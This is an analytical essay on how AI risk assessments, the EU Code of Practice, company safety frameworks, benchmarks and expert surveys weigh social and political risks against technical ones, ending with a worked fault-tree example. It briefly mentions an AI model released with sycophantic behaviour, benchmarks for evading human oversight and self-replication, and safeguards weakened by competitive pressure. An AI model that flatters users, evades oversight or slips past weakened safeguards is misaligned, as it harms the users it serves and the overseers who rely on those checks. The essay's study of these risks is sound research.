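Each company must also compile its own list of further possible risks. The broad types to consider are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, according to *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) by the Dutch organisation ALLAI. The company looks at the nature and sources of each possible risk and decides which ones are systemic and stem from its model. It must then write scenarios for every risk on the final list, analyse and estimate the risk, and decide whether the risk is acceptable before putting the model on the market.

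The Code includes social and political risks only if the company judges they belong. A company could leave many of them out in good faith, because it is looking for risks "stemming from the model". Mass unemployment would result from many companies' models and the decisions of thousands of employers. A race among developers doesn't stem from any one model either. The AI Act itself goes beyond the four named risks, and its recitals mention negative effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security.

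In *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025), the European Partnership for Democracy objects that the Code mentions specific dangers to democracy only in its definition of harmful manipulation. It wants a separate category for "civic discourse and electoral processes", which the EU's law on online platforms already has. Its examples include fake phone calls that discourage people from voting, forged election records, and governments that use AI without disclosing how it reaches decisions. Harmful manipulation arguably already covers the phone calls, but not the governments, which may not be deceiving anyone. The government example is closer to the ways AI could weaken democracy without propaganda.

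The Commission appointed three chairs and six vice-chairs to draft the Code's chapter on safety. They describe themselves as independent AI experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking, in a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The chairs included Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who also advised on the International AI Safety Report. Daniel Privitera, one of the vice-chairs, was the lead writer of that report's 2025 edition. Some of the same people therefore led work, in overlapping periods, on a report with six systemic risks and a code with four quite different ones. Here too, a document's purpose seems to matter more than its authors' training. A report can describe unemployment without assigning it to anyone, but the Code has to specify what a particular company should check.

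Pressure from companies is a rival explanation. The European Partnership for Democracy reports that nearly half the participants in the drafting came from industry and only 11% from civil society, and that short deadlines made it hard for small organisations to contribute. Attendance figures aren't evidence of who influenced the text, and the Partnership wants more space for its own subject. But if Birhane and colleagues are right about how the drafters diluted the Code, the need for a workable document is only part of the explanation.

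### What companies promise to check

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored 12 companies' published safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the top scorer on each criterion would have scored 54%.

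The frameworks concentrate on risk categories that companies choose in advance, typically cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to search for unknown risks. If one of these companies leaves a political failure path off its initial list, it has no procedure for adding it later.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, a social risk, from its framework. The first version, from December 2023, had tracked it as one of four categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The company said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025.

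Since the change, OpenAI still addresses persuasion through its rule against using ChatGPT for political campaigns, which may do more good than a laboratory test of how convincing the model is. But the rule applies only once the product is out, so it can't delay a release as a framework's threshold can. OpenAI has also committed to assessing harmful manipulation by signing the EU Code.

The frameworks are also weak on company governance. Stelling and colleagues found the largest gap between typical and best practice there, with a median score of 20%, while combining the best available practices would score 75%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. These arrangements affect who can stop a launch, which was the problem when OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite its testers'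 doubts. They require no scientific breakthrough, and other high-risk industries already have them. A framework without them in effect holds the institution constant, because it relies on managers to resist commercial pressure.

Several companies also measure their models' risk relative to what competitors have released. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. Once one company has released a dangerous model, the next can argue that its own adds little to the danger.

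These scores need some caution because Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what they do, and checked whether a commitment was present without judging its quality. Their standard comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-authored the new one. The frameworks also have technical gaps. For loss of control, companies mostly described open research questions instead of precautions they could take.

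The wording of frameworks matters more now that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish them and allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own. This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also to make fewer. Some commitments had already become weaker, without clear justification, by the time Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks.

### What the tests measure

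*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) found that public benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare models, test for discrimination and neglect rogue AI. This is the opposite of what one might expect from a technically dominated field. The paper examined how well these benchmarks cover the properties that the EU Code associates with systemic risk. These include 13 capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself, and nine propensities, such as hallucination (stating falsehoods as facts).

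Prandi and colleagues reviewed the public documents of five leading developers and chose six benchmarks, five in common use and one newer. Together these contain 194,955 questions. Human experts labelled a sample of 597, marking every property each question tested. The researchers then compared three language models with the experts and used the best one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

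| Property | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Replicating or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

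The three zeros are all for technical capabilities that matter for loss of control, which many safety researchers consider the most serious risk. These zeros are hard to reconcile with the idea that technical assessors simply test what worries technical people. A more mundane explanation is that developers reuse old benchmarks that are easy to run. MMLU, the largest of the six, consists of exam questions in 57 subjects and makes up more than half the collection.

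The zeros are less alarming than they look, however, because they cover only evidence that the public can inspect, and companies may know more than they publish. Prandi and colleagues deliberately left out confidential tests by outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which specialise in dangerous capabilities. Their six benchmarks also exclude SecureBio, a biosecurity test that they list and that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported using.

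The large numbers are just as questionable. One benchmark supplies 96% of the questions on bias, and it covers nine protected characteristics from a mainly Western point of view. Prandi and colleagues also report that 88% of all the questions bear on harmful manipulation, compared with 0.4% for loss of control. But they reach 88% by counting hallucination and bias as components of manipulation, and by treating any factual exam question as a test of hallucination. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. On that narrower count, the benchmarks also barely test harmful manipulation, the most political of the Code's four risks.

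Thousands of questions on bias also don't amount to coverage of political failure paths. A bias benchmark checks whether a model relies on stereotypes in its answers, which can't show whether a welfare office will let people appeal against the model's decisions. The Code has a third group of properties, affordances, which concern how people deploy and use a model, but Prandi and colleagues mapped only the other two, capabilities and propensities. Their list has no entry for competition between developers or loss of political influence, so their method couldn't have found that questions on those were missing.

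Public testing has improved since then. Emmerson and colleagues assembled 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, covering each of the Code's four risks, and ran them on 18 models from nine developers. Seven of the nine developers got their worst safety score on harmful manipulation. Companies may have worked less on this risk, but its measurement is also less reliable. When Emmerson and colleagues reworded the questions to make them harder to recognise, a human checker found that the reworded manipulation questions were the least likely to test the same harm as the originals.

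Larger surveys confirm that the tests focus on familiar problems with models. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) examined 40 benchmarks for AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks by themselves. They sorted the risks into ten categories, all of which concern what agents do and the effects of their actions. Even among these technical risks, the benchmarks mostly test for attacks from outside and less for dangers that originate in the agent.

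Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test only known risks that the designers had defined beforehand. Only two tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, so most would not rate a dangerous answer as worse than a rude one. Yu and colleagues recommend that every benchmark state which risks it excludes. About a third of those they reviewed did so. The International AI Safety Report has a footnote naming some of the topics it dropped.

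## How do technical experts rank social and political risks when they are asked?

An assessment can list a social or political risk and still give it too little weight. If technical experts habitually do this, it should show when they rate many risks at once. Nobody knows the correct ratings, so the useful comparisons are between social and technical risks, and between technical experts and other people. In several large surveys that compare social and technical risks, experts took the social risks seriously. Good comparisons between professions are much harder to find.

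### Twenty-four risks, rated by 272 experts

The MIT survey that placed competitive dynamics among the five most severe risks is the most detailed of these. Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran it as a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The core team worked at MIT and in the School of Psychology at the University of Queensland.

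The 272 experts recruited came from 37 countries and had either worked on AI risk or governance for at least two years or made at least three substantial research contributions to it. Of them, 214 finished all three rounds. The 24 risks came from a taxonomy that condenses 1,725 entries in 74 earlier lists.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the five years to September 2030. For example, an expert might put 30 points on "substantial", 20 on "severe", 10 on "catastrophic" and the rest on the two lower levels. Saeri and colleagues averaged the points given to "catastrophic" to get a chance of catastrophe. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue as before, with no new precautions against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

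| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

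"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own aims. "Misalignment" means that an AI system acts against human goals or values.

The experts thought power centralization was about as likely to end in catastrophe as misalignment, the classic worry of AI safety research, with the race between developers close behind. They put governance failure, where rules and oversight can't keep up with AI, at about 14%. The order near the top means little because the margins of error overlap. For example, the 95% interval is 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralization and 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities.

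Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) points out that it would be wrong to add these figures up because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

With mitigations, five risks still had a probability above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%. Power centralization was at 11%, as was inequality and unemployment. Power centralization kept about three fifths of its original probability. One expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", arguing that the companies developing AI are often also the best placed to benefit from it. Saeri and colleagues write that safeguards on models can't solve problems of this kind, which are matters for competition policy, labour protection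 and government.

The experts considered developers of general-purpose AI, along with the governments, regulators and standards bodies that make the rules, mainly responsible for addressing the risks. Saeri and colleagues worry that both groups could fail together, because competitive pressure gives companies a reason to lobby for weaker regulation. Their study, whose participants include many technical researchers, thus describes how the AI race could lead to regulatory capture.

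Competitive dynamics had the largest proportional drop of the risks in the table, from 16.6% to 7%, but this result is partly built into the scenario. Experts had to assume that companies and governments make sensible efforts, and the danger of a race is that they don't. The 7% therefore applies only if the race has already eased. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how likely these sensible efforts are, although all the lower figures depend on them.

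### A million deaths, $100 billion or the end of democracy

To compare a cyberattack with a collapse of democracy, Saeri and colleagues needed a single scale for ten areas of harm. These are the thresholds for three of them:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
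| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

On this scale, an authoritarian takeover is as bad as losing $100 million. A takeover counts as a catastrophe only if democracy collapses worldwide or the regime becomes permanent, whereas a loss of $100 billion counts even if nobody dies.

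The 18% for power centralization could therefore mean that the experts saw a real chance of permanent authoritarian rule by 2030, or that they thought AI would cost everyone outside a few companies $100 billion. The definition allows both readings because it covers concentrated power and the unfair distribution of benefits. It doesn't mention coups, so we can't tell from the figure how many experts share the worries of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar.

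Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. If so, experts who gave weapons and power centralization similar chances of catastrophe in effect rated power centralization the bigger danger.

Other features of the design probably lower the ratings of social risks. Saeri and colleagues think people may find it easier to picture a security disaster than a gradual economic shift. Five years is also a short time for the sort of decline that Kulveit and colleagues or Kasirzadeh describe, so a low rating may be correct up to 2030 but of little use for judging the risk in 2045.

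Many social harms existed before AI, which makes it hard to say how much of the damage AI causes. One expert asked whether to count all the harm from a biased system or only the extra harm compared with a world without it. The expert's example was a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. It overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants, and the expert put the resulting deaths at dozens to hundreds a year. But the alternative may be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance wouldn't cover. Depending on the comparison, the formula might account for all of those deaths or only a few.

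The headings can also hide political causes. One expert rating "unfair discrimination" was thinking of governments that deliberately use AI against minorities such as the Uyghurs. Someone skimming the list would probably take the heading to mean biased software, not state persecution.

Peter Slattery, one of the study's core researchers, describes competitive dynamics as "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. Suppose a company rushes out a model to beat a rival, and the model helps someone build a weapon that kills people. An expert could count the deaths under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities or weapons. If most experts chose weapons, the rating for competitive dynamics would be too low, even though everyone understood that competition had contributed to the deaths.

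### The three risks that worried them most

The experts rated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise. At most 80 people rated power centralization, and at most 34 rated environmental harm. People often study a danger because it already alarms them, so differences between the ratings partly reflect how alarmed each group of specialists was. The ratings also can't show whether technical experts underrate political risks, because a computer scientist who knew little about politics could skip those risks.

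One question avoids this problem. Saeri and colleagues showed everyone all 24 risks and asked them to choose up to three that concerned them most over the next five years. These were the most common choices:

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
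| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

"Disinformation and influence" includes surveillance and censorship as well as propaganda. "Loss of consensus reality" means people no longer agree on basic facts, which weakens social cohesion and politics. If the experts had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. Power centralization received nearly twice that and trailed the top-ranked risk by fewer than ten people.

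This is better evidence than the severity ratings, and it counts against the idea that experts on AI risk neglect politics. But it measures concern, which people may base on a risk's severity, its likelihood or how often they read about it. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but 20th for severity.

Saeri and colleagues deliberately recruited a mixture of technical, policy, ethics and risk-management people, so the panel's answers are not those of technical experts alone. More than half of the panel, 155 people, claimed expertise in governance failure. The only more common specialism was the transparency of AI systems, with 163. Among those who named their type of employer, 102 worked at universities, 12 for governments and nine for frontier AI companies.

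Saeri and colleagues break the panel down by region, gender, employer and area of expertise, but not by discipline, so readers can't tell from the paper whether engineers and political scientists gave different answers. Their data are public, so anyone can check whether the files allow a split by discipline. Area of expertise would be a poor substitute, since most people claimed several areas and a computer scientist may well claim to understand governance.

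Self-selection probably raised all the probability estimates. The team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 took part. Others volunteered through a public form, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are likely to be more worried than those who don't. Saeri and colleagues recognise this and note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. A uniformly worried panel could still rank the risks correctly, but it wouldn't if one group of specialists was more worried than the rest.

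### What AI researchers say when they can tick every box

Surveys of published AI researchers address the question more directly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey dates from October 2023, so it records what researchers thought less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT.

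Grace and colleagues gave 1,345 of the researchers 11 scenarios and asked how much concern each one deserved over the next thirty years. These five had the largest shares of "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
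| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

More than 30% of respondents thought each of the other six deserved at least substantial concern. When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, authoritarian control came third, inequality fourth, bias sixth, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals seventh. We would expect researchers who cared only about technical failure to produce nearly the opposite ranking.

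An important exception was the scenario in which near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless. This scenario, the closest of the 11 to gradual disempowerment, ranked ninth. The researchers were much more worried about dictators, a familiar danger, than about people losing their economic leverage without a dictator being involved.

Their forecasts may explain why respondents ranked economic powerlessness low. Respondents collectively gave an even chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people by 2116. Someone who expects full automation that late has little reason to worry about it in the next thirty years. But when Grace and colleagues asked about every *task* instead of every occupation, the date was 2047. The two questions are nearly equivalent, yet the answers differ by 69 years. If the low rank rests on the later date, it could result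 from how people happened to picture automation.

The question's format also favors social risks. Respondents could report substantial concern about all 11 scenarios without having to choose between deepfakes and engineered viruses. As Grace and colleagues point out, the answers also don't distinguish scenarios that respondents think are likely from those they think would be disastrous. The 86% figure for false information could simply reflect that nearly everyone had already seen a deepfake.

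The same survey is better known for its numbers on extinction. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, depending on how Grace and colleagues worded the question. So the researchers who were concerned about misinformation and authoritarian rule also took extinction seriously.

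### What they say in their own words

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), who work in the science and technology studies department at University College London, object in *What are AI researchers worried about?* to asking researchers for the probability of extinction. They argue that such questions hide how much researchers disagree and imply that they have privileged access to the future. Their own survey, from June and July 2024, included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

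O'Donovan and colleagues collected 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of answers mentioned existential risk. The researchers present this finding as a corrective to the focus of AI safety research on long-term, speculative dangers.

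This doesn't contradict Grace and colleagues. Someone can think that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already a problem. Asking people for their main worry doesn't show how likely they think other outcomes are.

The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues divided the categories. They counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Adding these to existential risk gives up to 12%, which would be larger than any single category, though some answers may be counted more than once. Combining power concentration (3.9%), inequality (3.8%), profit-driven development (3.2%) and criticism of technology companies (2.1%) similarly gives up to 13% for political and economic worries. With these broader categories, the two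 kinds of worry would look about equally common.

Nearly 25% of the researchers' answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as an old pattern, in which people treat a technology and its creators as neutral and blame its users. Few answers dealt with institutions. Regulation that was too strict, too weak or badly designed appeared in 4.0%, and the lack of public participation in 0.1%. International competition and conflict appeared in 0.2%, which is fewer than ten people.

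Yet the experts in the Delphi study gave competitive dynamics a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and weapons at the top of the list. The people and dates were different, and the Delphi panel included many specialists in governance. Saeri and colleagues also put competition on the list and defined it. People may agree that a race is dangerous when somebody mentions it, but not think of it themselves.

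Other answers in the UCL survey fit this explanation. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether the technology industry has too big a role in setting priorities for AI research, a majority agreed that it does. Two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects in the world. Most of these researchers evidently had views on corporate power, though few named it as their main worry.

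The staff who draw up a developer's own list of further risks under the EU Code are in much the same position as researchers answering an open question. They may think of hackers and careless users long before they think of their own company's race with its competitors. A checklist that included competition and weak regulation would be a simple remedy, but it would help only with risks that its writers had thought of, and a company could still list its own haste and do nothing about it.

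Answers also varied with researchers' beliefs about the technology and with gender. Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (usually meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities) was inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment than those who didn't (5% against 1%), and much less likely to worry about hype (2% against 10%). Women named bias twice as often as men (8% against 4%). Comparing only computer scientists with social scientists would not show such differences within a single profession.

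Self-selection is also a serious problem here. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers. About 7.6% started the survey, and the final dataset contains 4,260 people, roughly 4% of those invited. Researchers without strong opinions about society probably ignored the invitation. In addition, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, while companies write the safety frameworks and decide on launches. Researchers in companies were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI risks. They mentioned jobs slightly more often than university researchers did, and almost never mentioned the environment.

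### Do other people rank the risks differently?

O'Donovan and colleagues compared AI researchers' answers with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Given a list of possible negative effects of AI, both groups chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact. O'Donovan and colleagues had expected the two groups to disagree about which harms matter, as they should if researchers had a peculiarly technical view of risk.

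The groups disagreed far more about the benefits. In the British survey, 36% of the public thought AI couldn't have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers. 28% of the public thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 9% of researchers. Researchers may therefore rank a social risk the same as the public does but be less willing to delay a product because of it. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later, although those in Britain gave similar answers to the rest. Both groups could also overlook a failure path that is hard to imagine, such as gradual disempowerment.

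The ideal way to find out whether profession matters is to ask several professions the same questions at the same time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), known as LEAP, has a suitable design. It surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month about the future of AI. The experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, so computer scientists made up less than a quarter of the group.

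In May and June 2026, the panel forecast political and physical disasters in the same survey. LEAP's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers under slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and under rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. The eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population at 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. With slow progress, those estimates were 0.08% and 1%.

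These experts didn't regard political failure as a remote possibility. But the 25% doesn't measure the risk from AI, because the question was about how many large economies would be authoritarian, not why. To estimate AI's contribution, we would need the probability of the same event without rapid AI progress. LEAP reports only that the median expert's unconditional forecast was for the number of authoritarian states to stay at about two, China and Russia. The loss of democracy in two countries would be terrible, but the deaths of 800 million people would be far worse, so even a much lower probability of those deaths could justify more attention.

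In explaining their answers, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that fast progress is dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. Both groups thought the response of institutions was uncertain and could decide the outcome, so an assessment that assumes institutions will not change leaves out this disagreement.

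LEAP also asked about a smaller disaster, a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. The question almost requires technical answers like these because it asks about a single event, which excludes a slow loss of wages or political influence.

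These answers give some reason to doubt the Delphi percentages. LEAP's experts thought that if the smaller disaster happened at all, it had a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying this by their 62% gives the smaller disaster roughly a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% from dangerous capabilities alone, even though its threshold was a million deaths instead of 50. Two differences between the studies explain part of the gap. Saeri and colleagues used averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP used medians. The Delphi definition of catastrophe also included harms such as a total loss of privacy. Still, the Delphi study is a safer guide to which risks experts consider comparable than to how likely any of them is.

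Political forecasts are particularly sensitive to definitions. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Most people would call that a restriction, but it didn't meet LEAP's definition because Anthropic had already released the models.

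LEAP's summary of this survey groups all the experts together when comparing them with superforecasters and the public, so it doesn't show whether computer scientists were less worried about democracy than economists or think-tank researchers were. The panel had about 60 computer scientists and 60 economists in 2025, enough to detect a large difference between the two groups, but probably not a small one.

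## How can an engineering-style assessment lose a social cause?

Someone can agree with the LEAP panel that institutions could determine whether AI leads to a catastrophe and still produce a risk estimate that takes those institutions for granted. The usual method of calculating accident risk can leave out a deadline, a budget cut or a rival's launch at several steps, without anyone deciding to ignore it.

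The method is probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers compute the chance of an accident from the chances of the component failures that lead to it. They developed it mostly for nuclear power plants, where the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 made it famous, and later applied it to spacecraft, chemical plants and oil platforms. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) reports that few people have applied it to general-purpose AI. But a company uses the same reasoning when it argues that a model is safe because several safeguards would all have to fail at once for it to cause harm.

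### From a boundary to a number

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot will help a criminal with a serious cyberattack. The company has two safeguards: a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and reviewers who read suspicious conversations and can cut them off. A simple assessment has four steps.

1. Draw a boundary around the system. Here it might enclose the model, the filter and the reviewers.
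2. List the initiating events, meaning anything that could start an accident. One is a criminal asking for help.
3. Build a fault tree. The accident goes at the top, and the assessors work downwards through the failures that could produce it. An "and" gate joins failures that must all happen: the filter misses the request and the reviewers miss the conversation. An "or" gate joins alternatives: the reviewers miss it because they are careless, or because nobody is on duty.
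4. Estimate the probability of each failure at the bottom and work back up. At an "and" gate the assessors multiply the probabilities. At an "or" gate they add them, which is close enough when the probabilities are small.

A full assessment also covers the size of the damage and the uncertainty in each input. The National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, written for a review of oil-spill risks in Alaska, recommends presenting the result as a set of curves. Each curve shows the yearly chance of a spill larger than any given size, and the spread between the curves shows how unsure the analysts are.

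An assessment can lose a social cause at the first step, when assessors draw the system's boundary. If the boundary includes only the model, the filter and the reviewers, a competitor's launch falls outside it. The launch can still hurry the reviewers, but this affects the result only if someone thinks to change their failure rate. Wisakanto and colleagues see a similar danger in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument is easier to make for a narrow setting, so assessors may choose a narrower setting than the one in which people will use the system.

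The list of failures can also be too narrow. *Task Decomposition in Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring and Joe, 2014) describes how analysts in nuclear risk assessments start with hardware faults and ask which of them a person could trigger. The alternative is to start with people's tasks, look for possible mistakes, and then work out which ones are dangerous. Analysts who start with the hardware may never consider a mistake that doesn't match a fault on their list.

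### Two safeguards and a deadline

The following numbers for the company's safeguards are invented. In normal conditions, which hold in 90% of cases, the filter and the reviewers each fail 1% of the time. In the other 10%, the company is under competitive pressure. Engineers have loosened the filter because it annoyed customers, the reviewers have too much to read, and each safeguard fails 20% of the time. Within either condition, one safeguard's failure doesn't make the other's more likely.

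| How the assessors calculate | Chance that both fail | Failures per million dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| Test in normal conditions, then multiply (1% × 1%) | 0.01% | 100 |
| Average each safeguard over all conditions, then multiply (2.9% × 2.9%) | 0.084% | 841 |
| Multiply within each condition, then average | 0.409% | 4,090 |

Only the last row is right. The 2.9% is 90% of 1% plus 10% of 20%. The correct answer is 90% of 0.01% plus 10% of 4%, since 20% times 20% is 4%.

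The assessors in the top row made two mistakes, which together make their estimate too low by a factor of about 41. First, they measured the safeguards only when conditions were good. Correcting this raises the estimate from 0.01% to 0.084%, or about 8 times. Second, they assumed that the safeguards fail independently. Multiplying 2.9% by 2.9% is valid only if they do, but here both get worse at the same moments. Correcting this raises the estimate almost another 5 times.

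The independence error is harder to notice. A company might record every failure of its filter and its reviewers for a year and get an accurate rate of 2.9% for each. Multiplying those rates would still give much too low a figure for how often both fail together. The true rate for two such safeguards is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of that rate across conditions. Here the variance contributes 0.325 of the 0.409 percentage points. If conditions never changed, the variance would be zero and simple multiplication would work.

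About 98% of the double failures happen under pressure, so the obvious technical improvement, making both safeguards ten times more reliable in normal conditions, only reduces the failures from 4,090 per million to 4,001. Halving the time the company spends under pressure reduces them to 2,095. Adding a third safeguard of the same kind reduces them to 801, but tests in normal conditions would have led the company to expect only one per million.

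Extra safeguards can also do harm. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) uses this case to argue that backups are among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and favors removing the hazard or simplifying the design.

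In engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when one event disables or weakens several components. The textbook examples are physical, such as a flood that reaches both the main pump and its backup, but a deadline can have the same effect. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, NASA gave all its shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to a launch needed for the International Space Station. Dulac and colleagues think it conveyed to staff that the schedule came first, whatever managers said about safety. Because such a message reaches everyone, it could make an inspector and the person who checks the inspector's work careless at the same time.

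OpenAI's sycophantic update may be another case. If eagerness to launch weakened both the automated tests and the response to the expert testers' doubts, it would be wrong to treat the two as independent chances to catch the problem.

Specialists already know this. The National Academies include human and organizational errors among the common causes that analysts should consider. An assessor who multiplies the failure rates of two safeguards without checking for a shared cause is therefore misusing the method, and the critics are objecting to a common practice rather than to something the mathematics requires.

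### Safeguards on paper and in tests

The numbers at the bottom of a fault tree usually describe a safeguard that was built, and is used, as intended. In *Management Errors and System Reliability*, Paté-Cornell and Bea (1992) point out that many analysts implicitly assume that engineers designed the system to the proper standards and workers built it as designed. These analysts then give too much attention to extreme loads, such as a giant wave, because little else can destroy a perfectly built structure.

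NASA's shuttle program shows how far practice can drift from written rules. The shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could lead to its loss, though some had backups. Dulac and colleagues report that at any one time NASA had over 3,000 waivers in force, each allowing flights to continue before engineers had fully resolved a problem. The waivers weren't necessarily reckless, since the shuttle could never have flown if engineers had to settle every uncertainty first. But an assessor who read only the rules wouldn't have known that the shuttle was flying with so many problems not fully resolved.

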